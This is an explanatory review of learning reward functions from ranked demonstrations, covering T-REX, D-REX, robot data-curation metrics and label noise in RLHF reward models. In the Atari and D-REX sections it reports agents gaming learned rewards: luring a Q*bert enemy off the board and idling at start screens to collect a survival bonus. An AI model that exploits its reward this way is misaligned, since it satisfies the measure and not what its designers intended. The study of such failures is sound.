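# Who ranks demonstrations, and how ranking errors change what a model learns

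## How a ranking of demonstrations becomes a reward function

Learning from ranked demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what counts as good behaviour from recorded examples ranked from worst to best. Each example, called a demonstration, may be a robot folding a towel, a person playing a video game, or a written answer to a question. The ranking can come from an expert, a crowd of paid workers, another AI model, a game score, or an assumption such as "later attempts are better". Researchers use these methods when they can tell better behaviour from worse but cannot write a formula for what they want.

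The older way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, trains a system to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. It picks up skills that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from the survey *Physical AI*, 2026), but it also picks up mistakes. One experiment in *AWLS* (2026) took simulated robot runs that nearly always succeeded, added noise to the actions until fewer than 20 percent succeeded, and mixed the clean runs with the noisy ones. Behaviour cloning reproduced both kinds because it treats all demonstrations alike. Such mixed data are common outside the laboratory. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving records from electric vehicles, where skill varies widely and nobody has noted who drives well.

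Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and then trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The result can in principle outdo the demonstrator, but Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the standard versions search for a reward function under which the demonstrator already looks near-optimal. If a driver always brakes too late, for example, the search ends with a reward function that favours late braking. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attribute the problem to maximum-likelihood fitting, which tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often, good or bad.

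Now suppose that a passenger has ranked ten drives by this driver from worst to best. The driver brakes late in all ten, so late braking cannot explain why one drive was better than another, and the reward function must depend on some other difference. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, which is a problem for the older approach. The ranking rules it out, because a zero reward gives every drive the same total and so cannot explain why any drive ranked above another. But if the driver brakes equally late in all ten drives, the ranking contains no evidence that late braking is bad, because rankings reveal only mistakes that vary from run to run.

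### The Bradley-Terry model

A trajectory is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in one run; in a video game, a state might be a few consecutive screen images. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Its true return is the total under the objective that people actually intended, which researchers know only in test settings such as games and simulators. A policy is the rule the trained system uses to choose actions. A pairwise comparison labels one of two demonstrations as better, and a complete ranking of n demonstrations contains n(n − 1)/2 such comparisons. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a ranking puts in the same order as the true return.

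To get from comparisons to numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952; Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its uses in sport, psychology and machine learning. Each item has a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two runs A and B with returns R(A) and R(B):

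P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose a candidate reward function gives run A a return of 3 and run B a return of 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives A an 88 percent chance of winning the comparison. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same figure, and equal returns would give 50 percent.

Fitting works backwards from the judge's labels, which are known, to the returns, which are not. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the labels become probable. It measures the misfit with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's label. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the judge preferred A and 2.13 if the judge preferred B. In the second case, the algorithm will narrow the gap between the two returns and continue until B's return is higher than A's, unless other comparisons counteract this.

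Giving each item one score has two limitations. The model cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the scores have no absolute meaning. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that the scores are meaningful only for ordering items like those compared in training. This matters because a policy trained on the scores may soon produce runs unlike any the judge compared.

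### T-REX, step by step

Brown and colleagues built their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation or T-REX, on this model. Its best-known tests used eight Atari video games.

The first step is to order the demonstrations from worst to best. For most of the games, the team trained an ordinary game-playing agent on the real score, saved copies of it at intervals early in training, and recorded one full game from each of twelve copies. They then sorted the twelve recordings by true score. The rankings in these main experiments therefore had no errors, although the team also tried shuffled, crowdsourced and time-ordered rankings. The play was poor, and the best of the twelve Breakout games scored only 32 points.

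Twelve demonstrations give only 66 comparisons, which is very little for a neural network that reads raw screen images. So in the second step, the algorithm picks two runs, takes a piece of 50 to 100 observations from each, and repeats this until it has 6,000 pairs. For Enduro, a racing game, it needed thinned-out versions of whole runs instead. In the third step, each piece inherits the ranking of its run, so the piece from the better run always counts as better than the one it is paired with.

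A piece of a higher-ranked run is often no better than a piece of a lower-ranked one. A player who loses early may have played the first half-minute well, and a high-scoring game contains stretches in which nothing happens. The training labels are therefore noisy even when the ranking has no errors, and T-REX relies on this noise averaging out over thousands of pieces. Mistakes in the ranking are less likely to average out, because each one affects many pairs of pieces at once. With 6,000 pairs and 66 comparisons, each comparison labels about 90 pairs on average, so a judge who puts two runs in the wrong order mislabels all of those pairs.

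Brown and colleagues also required the piece from the better run to start at the same moment as the piece from the worse run, or later. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and it worked better than free sampling. It also encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on, a bias the team intended and acknowledges.

The fourth step fits the reward function. The network takes four consecutive frames and outputs one number. The algorithm adds these numbers over each piece, treats the sums as returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The team blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen, because the network could otherwise have relied on the score instead of learning about play. The fifth step is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a new agent plays for 50 million frames to maximise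 the learned reward, without access to the real one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, while a form of behaviour cloning that works from observation alone scored below the average demonstration in all eight. The T-REX scores are averages over 30 plays, but they come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance.

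In some games, a perfect ranking still produced a bad reward function. In Hero, a maze game with several competing goals, the trained agent scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Q*bert is probably not a real success, even though its result looks like the best in the table. The learned reward tracked the true score badly, and the agent earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the reward function captured what the judge had in mind.

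Results on simulated robots were also mixed. With the poorest set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best run covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX reached 46.9, and an agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. With a better set of demonstrations for Ant, a four-legged robot, the best run covered 54.6 and T-REX only 7.3. Recordings of novice human players, again sorted by true score, led to better-than-human play in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In theoretical work, Kim and colleagues note that the guarantees for ranked methods concern improvement over the demonstrator, and they construct cases in which a ranking-based fit stays a fixed distance from any reward that would make the best policy optimal.

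### What became of the method

The Atari scores are seven years old, but the method is still in use, often as one part of a larger system. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) apply it to archives of recorded play in *TROFI*, a project led from the game company Electronic Arts. They rank a subset of the runs, fit a T-REX reward function to that subset, use the function to assign a reward to every state in the archive, and train a policy on the result without further play. Summed over twelve simulated-robot datasets and one 3D game, the normalised scores came to 1,051.9, compared with 616.4 for behaviour cloning and 1,026.4 for the same training with the true reward.

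Sestini and colleagues found that the inferred reward beat the true one because it was easier for the training algorithm to work with. In one dataset, rescaling the true reward also improved results. The inferred reward's advantage is therefore weak evidence that the ranking was good. Although the method is meant for human preferences, a program ranked the runs by their true reward, and the team chose the number of ranked runs that had worked best in preliminary trials. Encouragingly, the method needs few ranked runs. Ranking only 5 percent of the runs usually lowered performance only slightly, and for the one-legged robot Hopper that meant ten runs.

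Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used comparisons at a far larger scale in *Robometer*, with more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They formed pairs using simple rules, such as ranking an expert's run above a failed one, so they needed no new human labels. To measure how well the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful runs, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Training on progress labels alone gave a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed runs to compare raised it to 0.64. When the team used the model as a reward, an existing robot policy's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent.

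A model that orders whole runs well may still not give a useful reward at each step. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) correctly distinguished successful from failed runs in about 95 percent of pairs. But policies trained with its comparison-based version averaged only 19.4 percent on the evaluation measure, while those trained with a version that learned relations between levels of progress averaged 36.7 percent.

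### Rankings in language models

Developers use rankings to train language models in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is close to T-REX, with written answers in place of game runs. A wrong rank changes which answers the reward model favors, and so what the language model is trained to produce. The second use involves no reward function. A quality filter, a scoring rule that decides what stays in a training set, ranks web pages or worked answers, and the model trains on those that pass, so ranking errors change the text it learns from.

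### Random and systematic errors

A random ranking error is a wrong comparison unrelated to any feature of the demonstrations, as when a tired rater presses the wrong button. In the earlier example, run A should beat run B in 88 percent of comparisons. If the judge flips one label in five at random, A wins 73 percent. A still ranks above B, but the fitted difference between their returns shrinks from 2 to about 1. With enough comparisons, a fit can recover the right order as long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise drawn from the Bradley-Terry model reversed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the trend under study kept its shape, with a slightly looser fit.

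A systematic ranking error favors some feature, such as speed or length. Collecting more data does not help, because every new batch of labels favors the same feature and the reward function learns to reward it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain this for human raters: independent deviations around a stable preference average out, while a persistent shift in one direction passes into the reward model. They propose that strain from distressing annotation work could cause such a shift. That hypothesis is still untested, but the argument holds for any cause.

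Real labels usually contain both random and systematic errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that estimated noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50 percent, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If two judges each rank 80 percent of pairs correctly, but one makes occasional slips and the other chooses the longer run whenever the choice is close, only the second will teach a policy to stall.

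## Ranking by measurement: scores, success, duration and smoothness

Many rankings come from a measurement. A program records each run's game score, whether the robot finished the task, how long it took or how smoothly the arm moved, and sorts the runs by that number. Newer methods sort by an estimate of how much each run helps the trained policy. Measurement takes little effort, and using a fixed formula prevents careless slips. The remaining errors are mostly systematic, because the formula omits the same factors for every run.

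Ranking demonstrations by measurement requires someone to choose the measure. In the Atari experiments, the games' designers had already chosen the score. Brown and colleagues treated it as the true objective, so their main rankings were correct by definition. In other settings, a score may cover only part of what people want. For example, a racing score that counts overtaken cars does not count collisions.

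For robots, the nearest equivalent of a game score is task success. It separates a robot that folds the shirt from one that drops it, but it leaves all the successful runs tied. These ties matter because a dataset in which every run succeeds can still contain runs that make the trained policy worse, as Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *CUPID*. The simplest measure for ranking successful runs is duration.

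*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) used duration as a stand-in for operator efficiency on a two-armed robot that folds crumpled T-shirts. The team trained plain behaviour cloning on runs of up to 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the resulting policies folded 20 of 20 shirts, 2 of 20 and none, respectively. Duration clearly mattered here, but the team counted any attempt longer than 240 seconds as a failure. The two successes in the middle condition took 199 seconds on average, so some of the failures may have been slow folds rather than botched ones.

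The slow runs also contained useful stretches, which ranking whole runs by duration would have discarded along with the pauses. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate how fast the task was progressing at each moment, and used it to drop only the stalled stretches. The policy then folded 19 of 20 shirts with the 90-second limit and 14 of 20 with the 120-second limit.

### Smoothness and the power spectral density score

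Unskilled operators overshoot, correct themselves and shake. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, proposed measuring this with the power spectral density, or PSD. A Fourier transform splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, and the PSD gives the strength of each. Their score, W, adds these strengths over all frequencies and all three directions, and runs with a lower W rank higher. The idea is that a shaky path contains extra fast oscillations, which should raise W. The team intentionally made W independent of whether the run completed the task, because even failed runs can show useful recoveries.

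Training on the better half of the runs raised average success from 58 to 74 percent across eight simulated settings. When five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave, dropping 40 percent of their runs raised average success from 15 to 38 percent. Ranking a dataset took ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods. However, the policy results include no comparison with a random half of the data.

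Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that W does not measure smoothness at all. The proof is short. Let x(t) be the hand's position along one axis at step t of a run with T steps. The Fourier coefficient at frequency k is:

X(k) = Σₜ x(t) · e^(−2πikt/T)

Its squared size is a sum over all pairs of steps t and s, in which each product x(t)x(s) carries the factor e^(−2πik(t−s)/T). Now add up all T frequencies. If t and s are different steps, the factors cancel to zero. If they are the same step, every factor is 1 and the sum is T. Only the squared positions remain:

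Σₖ |X(k)|² = T · Σₜ x(t)² = T² · (mean squared position)

The other two axes contribute terms of the same form. W is therefore the length of the run times the sum of its squared positions. Shuffling the positions into random order would make the hand jump around the table but leave W unchanged. Adding over all frequencies erases the distinction between slow and fast oscillations that the Fourier transform was used to obtain.

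W therefore depends only on a run's length, T, and its distance from the coordinate origin. Within each of the three tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the mean squared position varied by only about 3 to 5 percent, so W was nearly a constant times T², and a run twice as long scored about four times as high. The rank correlation between W and length was 0.998, 0.999 and 0.993. On the middle task, selecting by W and selecting by length gave the same 150 runs out of 300. The proof does not cover every spectral measure. Spectral arc length, for instance, depends on how the energy is spread over frequencies.

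The policy gains that Sojib and colleagues reported may still be real. They compared W with path length and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but not with the number of time steps. Their largest gains came from a dataset recorded by lay users, whose runs were long and full of trial and error, so keeping the short runs may be sensible there. But anyone who uses W to remove shaky runs is actually removing slow ones, including careful ones.

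### Detecting bad runs and improving the policy

A measure that does capture smoothness can also rank a bad run above a good one. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven metrics on simulated runs in which a scripted controller picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi added defects to 40 percent of the runs. In one version the defects were slight, such as a tremor, noisy actions or an early cut-off. In the other, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object on the way. The metrics received the states and actions but not the labels.

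Bedi measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen clean run ranks above a randomly chosen defective one, which is pairwise accuracy restricted to pairs of one clean and one defective run. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. For each metric, Bedi then trained a policy on 150 of the runs that the metric kept and counted how often the policy succeeded.

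| Metric | Detection, slight damage | Detection, dropped object | Policy success, dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to similar runs | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average run | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Entropy (variation in actions) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Ensemble of action statistics | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
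| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No filtering | – | – | 36.0% |
| Clean runs only | – | – | 62.7% |

Smoothness ranked runs that dropped the object above clean runs about three times in four, and the ensemble did nearly as badly. Entropy was only slightly worse than guessing on dropped objects, but it completely reversed the order on slight damage, because it ranks varied actions higher, and tremor and noise add variation. Only the two metrics that detected the drops used the states as well as the actions.

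Detecting dropped objects did not guarantee a better policy. The drops lowered the success rate by 26.7 percentage points, and filtering with the best metric recovered 12.0 of those points, which is 45 percent, although Bedi reports it as a third. Agreement with the average run detected the drops fairly well but recovered almost none of the lost success. Filtering by smoothness, entropy or the ensemble produced policies that did worse than the unfiltered one, but these differences were within the variation between training runs.

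The experiment used one task in one simple simulator, with three training runs per condition. Bedi also chose the defects so that one kind would show up in the actions and the other only in the states, which partly explains why action-only metrics detected drops poorly. The gap between detection and policy success, which does not follow from that choice, is the more useful result.

That gap was wider in a follow-up with more realistic physics. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) mixed 16 clean runs with 64 in which the robot dropped a bowl. At first, five metrics separated the two groups perfectly, but they were mostly measuring duration. Successful runs ended after about 325 steps, while failed ones continued to the limit of 500. After Bedi cut every run to 324 steps, detection by length fell from 1.00 to 0.50, and detection by outliers from 1.00 to 0.44.

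With run length controlled, the time at which the gripper first opened was the best detector of defective runs. It scored 0.80, but the policy trained on the runs selected this way succeeded in only 13.3 percent of attempts. Agreement with the average clean run scored 0.64, and the policy trained on that selection succeeded in 90.0 percent. The 90 percent figure needs caution because a mostly clean training set cannot explain it. Each metric kept 60 of the 80 runs, and only 16 of the 80 were clean, so at least 44 of the kept runs were defective. The agreement metric also used known clean runs as its reference, which a real user would first have to find.

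Another study by Bedi, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), tested choosing a suitable metric for each phase of a task, such as one for the grasp and another for the carry. It compared this with using the same metrics throughout and with using a single strong metric. Choosing by phase was not the best strategy on any of the three tasks, and it was the worst on two. Phases without a defect contributed uninformative scores that diluted the useful one.

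### Predictability as quality

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, started from the question of what makes behaviour easy to imitate. Their method, DemInf, ranks runs by their contribution to the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

The entropy H(A) measures how varied the actions are across the whole dataset, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain the action is once the situation is known. The difference between them is large when operators do many different things overall but act predictably in a given situation. If the score used only H(A | S), a robot that always made the same movement would get an excellent score.

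To estimate this from a few dozen or a few hundred runs, DemInf first compresses each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. It then estimates the contribution of every state-action pair from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and averages over the run. In runs by good operators, the score was lowest during the grasp, because the exact moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict. Without the averaging, a filter on single moments could have removed the grasp, which the task depends on.

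DemInf assumes that every run completes the task. A long pause can also raise a run's DemInf rank, because a robot that stands still is very predictable, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses beforehand. In a ranking by duration, the same pause can lower the run's rank.

In simulation, filtering with DemInf beat training on all the data by more than 10 percent on one task, and DemInf was the only method tested that beat it on a harder task. Tests on real robots also compared DemInf with training on a random half of the data. With a single-arm robot, DemInf did better than the random half on both tasks, but training on all the data did slightly better than DemInf on one of them, putting a pen in a cup. Each of these comparisons used only 15 attempts per policy. Half of the single-arm demonstrations also contained deliberate mistakes, so the bad ones were probably easier to find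 than in ordinary data.

### Estimated influence on the policy

A more direct approach is to ask how the policy's success would change if one run counted slightly more in training. CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, ranks runs by an estimate of this. Let J be the policy's expected return, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and let ε be a small extra weight on the training loss ℓ of run ξ. The influence of the run is the derivative of J with respect to ε:

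dJ/dε = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) approximates how the policy's parameters would shift if ξ had more weight, and ∇J converts that shift into a change in success. This approximation avoids retraining the policy once for every run.

The term ∇J has to come from experience, so the team lets the policy attempt the task 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A demonstration gains rank if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and loses rank if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

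The ranking therefore depends on the success label and on whether the attempts resemble later use. It also depends on an approximation meant for small changes, although the method uses it to remove many demonstrations at once. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation ignores interactions between demonstrations. For instance, two near-identical demonstrations may both look dispensable even though the policy needs one of them.

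Their clearest case against quality scores is a task in which a robot moves a recycling bin under a shelf. The operator slid the bin in 80 demonstrations, and in another 40 picked it up and repositioned it first. Sliding looked smoother. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and a policy trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. After selection with CUPID, the policy picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. DemInf treated the more variable pick-up demonstrations as lower quality, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

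The comparison gives CUPID an advantage, because its ranking used attempts with the altered bin, while DemInf uses only the recordings. It also shows a limit of ranking from recordings alone, since no measurement of the original runs could have revealed that the bin would change.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaced the practice attempts with a reference set, usually ten runs supplied by the user to show the desired behaviour. Its method, QoQ, ranks each training run by how much it should reduce the policy's error on that set. For every moment of a run, QoQ finds the reference moment with the most similar training gradient, meaning that learning from either would change the policy in nearly the same way. It then averages these similarities over the run. The user therefore sets the standard by choosing the reference runs, and a good strategy that appears in none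 of them may rank low.

In a simulated dataset of 100 successful and 100 failed runs, 99.4 percent of the data QoQ selected came from successful runs. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2 percent of attempts, compared with 76.0 percent for the best rival method. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 percent, respectively.

These tests mostly show that QoQ can separate failed runs from successful ones. Lee and colleagues kept as many runs as had truly succeeded, and they did not compare QoQ's selections with random subsets. One test had no failed runs, so it came closer to testing whether QoQ can rank good demonstrations. From 80 runs with peaches, mangoes, snacks and gum, QoQ selected the half most useful for handling a banana, and the policy reached 93.3 percent.

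### CuraEval and the size-matched random subset

Filtering changes both the average quality of the data and the amount, so comparing a curated subset with the full dataset mixes the two effects. Comparing the full dataset with a random subset that has as many runs as the curated one isolates the effect of having less data. If a model trained on a metric's selection does no better than one trained on the random subset, the ranking has not helped.

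Xu and colleagues built CuraEval around this test. They used three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark, each with 300 successful demonstrations by people of mixed skill. For the two main tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg, they used each metric to select 25, 50 or 75 percent of the demonstrations, then trained policies on the selected ones. Most of these were Diffusion Policies, a form of behaviour cloning. On each task, they trained all policies of the same type for the same number of steps. They trained 267 policies in the main experiments.

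The square-nut task gave the most informative results because a policy trained on all 300 runs succeeded in 79.7 percent of attempts, which left room for improvement. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Selection | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest runs | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| Lowest PSD score | 66.0 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Lowest jerk | – | 77.6 | 79.0 |
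| CUPID (Xu and colleagues' version) | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Diversity (geometric entropy) | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

At 50 percent, choosing the shortest runs beat the random half by 5.8 points, and choosing the runs with the least jerk beat it by 6.9. Both differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some simple metrics therefore do contain information about which runs are useful. But dropping a random half had cost 9.0 points, so even the better selections did not make up for the lost data. (The PSD score and length chose the same 150 runs here, so the half-point between them is noise.)

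In the main comparisons, no selection significantly beat training on all the data, though useful gains remain possible. For the version of CUPID that kept 75 percent of the data, the 95 percent interval for the difference from training on all of it ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. On the can task, training on all the data already gave 96.7 percent success, which left little room for improvement.

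The diversity-based selector, which ranked each run by how much removing it would reduce the dataset's variety, did much worse than random selection. With 25 percent of the runs kept, success on the square-nut task fell to 41.7 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the random subset. On the can task, success fell from 94.7 to 74.0 percent. Two more random subsets on the square-nut task gave 60.7 and 59.8 percent, so a lucky draw does not explain the gap.

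Clumsy runs are varied, so the diversity selector kept many of them. Of the 75 runs it kept on the square-nut task, 51 came from the lower-skill operators and only two from the higher-skill ones. Operator skill cannot fully explain the results, though, because two versions of another diversity selector matched in how many runs they kept from each skill group, yet their policies reached 47.0 and 58.0 percent. These selectors were adaptations, not the published methods. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), the source of one of them, reports that its full method generally beats random removal, but predicts that quality-based selection will do better when good and bad runs are mixed.

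CuraEval only partly conflicts with the favourable results for CUPID, DemInf and QoQ. Xu and colleagues did not test DemInf or QoQ, and their data contained no failed runs, whereas QoQ's largest gains came from removing failures. Agia and colleagues themselves found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the square-nut task, while about 15 percent of the data was enough for a simple lifting task. There is fairly strong evidence for filtering out failures and known mistakes, but much less evidence that discarding some successful demonstrations improves a policy.

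Rankings by influence also vary with the policy used to compute them. When Xu and colleagues computed the CUPID ranking with three separately trained policies, the rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31. Agia and colleagues had found that 25 to 50 practice attempts were enough for stable results on the same task, but they varied the number of attempts and used a single policy for scoring. CUPID may therefore add random errors to any systematic errors from its success label. Across the eight simulated settings tested by Sojib and colleagues, policies trained on CUPID's selections averaged 53 percent success, compared with 58 percent for policies trained on unfiltered data.

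The way success is measured can produce an apparent gain. Xu and colleagues first ran 50 attempts with each copy of a policy saved during training and reported the best copy's result. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 75 percent of the square-nut runs raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 percent. They then tested only the final copy, using 200 attempts and a common random seed. For the same three training seeds, the full dataset gave 80.5 percent and the shortest runs 79.5 percent. A second type of policy showed the same reversal.

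All three settings changed together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. According to Xu and colleagues, the tests in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* gave each of 20 saved copies of the model 50 attempts and took the best result. At a true success rate of 80 percent, the standard error of each estimate is nearly 6 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 is likely to be too high. Agia and colleagues avoided this bias in their simulated tests by averaging results over the last ten copies.

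## Rankings made by assumption: time order and added noise

Some methods rank runs by how they were produced instead of measuring each one. They assume either that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones, or that a policy does worse the more random actions it takes.

### Time order

If a learner improves with practice, recordings of their attempts can be ranked by timestamp without anyone watching them. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant) whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. As in the Atari tests, the runs came from saved copies of an agent still in training on the true reward. The team grouped the runs into overlapping stages, adding better runs at each stage. They applied T-REX to each stage twice, once with the runs ranked by true return and once with them ranked by time. The table shows the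 average distance the resulting policies covered over 25 trials.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | True order | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

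Time order did better than the true order in four cases and worse in four, and it beat the best demonstration in all but one. Its largest advantage, in stage 3 of HalfCheetah, is well within the noise, because the standard deviation there was 57.4 with time order and 3.8 with the true order. In stage 2 of Ant, both orders failed badly, so ranking errors cannot be the main cause of the failure.

These conditions favoured the assumption because an algorithm that trains on the true reward tends to improve, and the recordings came from early training, well before the agent reached its best level. The team also used the true return to decide which runs belonged in each stage, so only the order was obtained without labels. Human learners may get tired, stop improving, or try a new technique that makes them worse at first. Once a learner stops improving, ranking the later runs by time is close to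 ranking them at random. The errors become systematic when practice changes something besides quality. For example, if a trainee operating a robot arm becomes faster but more careless, time order may rank the careless runs highest.

### D-REX: ranking by added noise

Time order requires recordings of a learner who improves. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed that requirement with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, or D-REX, which generates its own worse runs:

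1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The team used a single run for each simulated robot and ten for each Atari game.
2. Let this clone attempt the task, but replace each action with a random one with probability ε. For the robots, the team used 20 noise levels with five runs at each. For Atari, they used five levels with 20 runs at each.
3. Rank each run above every run that had more noise, and treat runs with the same noise level as ties.
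4. Fit a reward function to this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.

For a robot, one unranked demonstration therefore yields 100 new runs and 4,750 comparisons. The idea is that a behaviour probably lowers the return if it is more common in the noisy runs, raises it if it is more common in the clean runs, and does not matter if it is equally common at every noise level.

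A short calculation explains why noise should hurt. Suppose that each situation has one right action out of |A| possible actions, and that the clone picks it with probability β. The chance of a wrong action is then:

P(wrong) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

The first term covers the clone's own mistakes, and the second covers random actions that happen to be wrong. With β = 0.8 and many possible actions, the chance of a wrong action rises from 20 percent without noise to 60 percent at ε = 0.5 and nearly 100 percent at ε = 1. With β = 0.1, the chance starts at 90 percent, so noise can raise it only slightly and the ranking contains little information. If β is below 1/|A|, the clone does worse than random guessing, and adding noise improves it.

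The calculation treats each step as independent and counts wrong actions without weighing their consequences, even though one wrong action may tip a robot over while ten others do no harm. Still, when Brown and colleagues measured the clones' average returns on two robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The final D-REX policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, D-REX's return was 972.9, compared with 187.7 for the demonstration. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the high score in Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game.

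### When more noise is not worse

A little noise can improve a clone. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone without randomness may never do so. The team therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2 percent instead of zero.

Noise can affect how long a run lasts as well as how skilled the play is. Random play tends to end a game early, so cleaner runs may last longer, and the learned reward function may end up rewarding survival. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and that some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. The team fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing for each game and ranking them last, a human judgment that took little effort.

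The D-REX paper tested whether the method had learned more than survival by training other agents on a constant reward of 1 per time step. These agents beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so survival may explain part of D-REX's success there. It does not explain the results in Enduro and Seaquest, where an idle player can prolong the game indefinitely. The survival agents scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX scored 247.9 and 801.

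Pong was the only task in which D-REX failed to beat the best demonstration, scoring −9.5 even though the clone had scored 8.6. Huo, Wang and Xu repeated the Pong test in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023) with a much weaker clone, which scored −13.0. D-REX scored −20.6, slightly below random play at −20.2. The poor clone probably contributed to the second failure but cannot explain the first.

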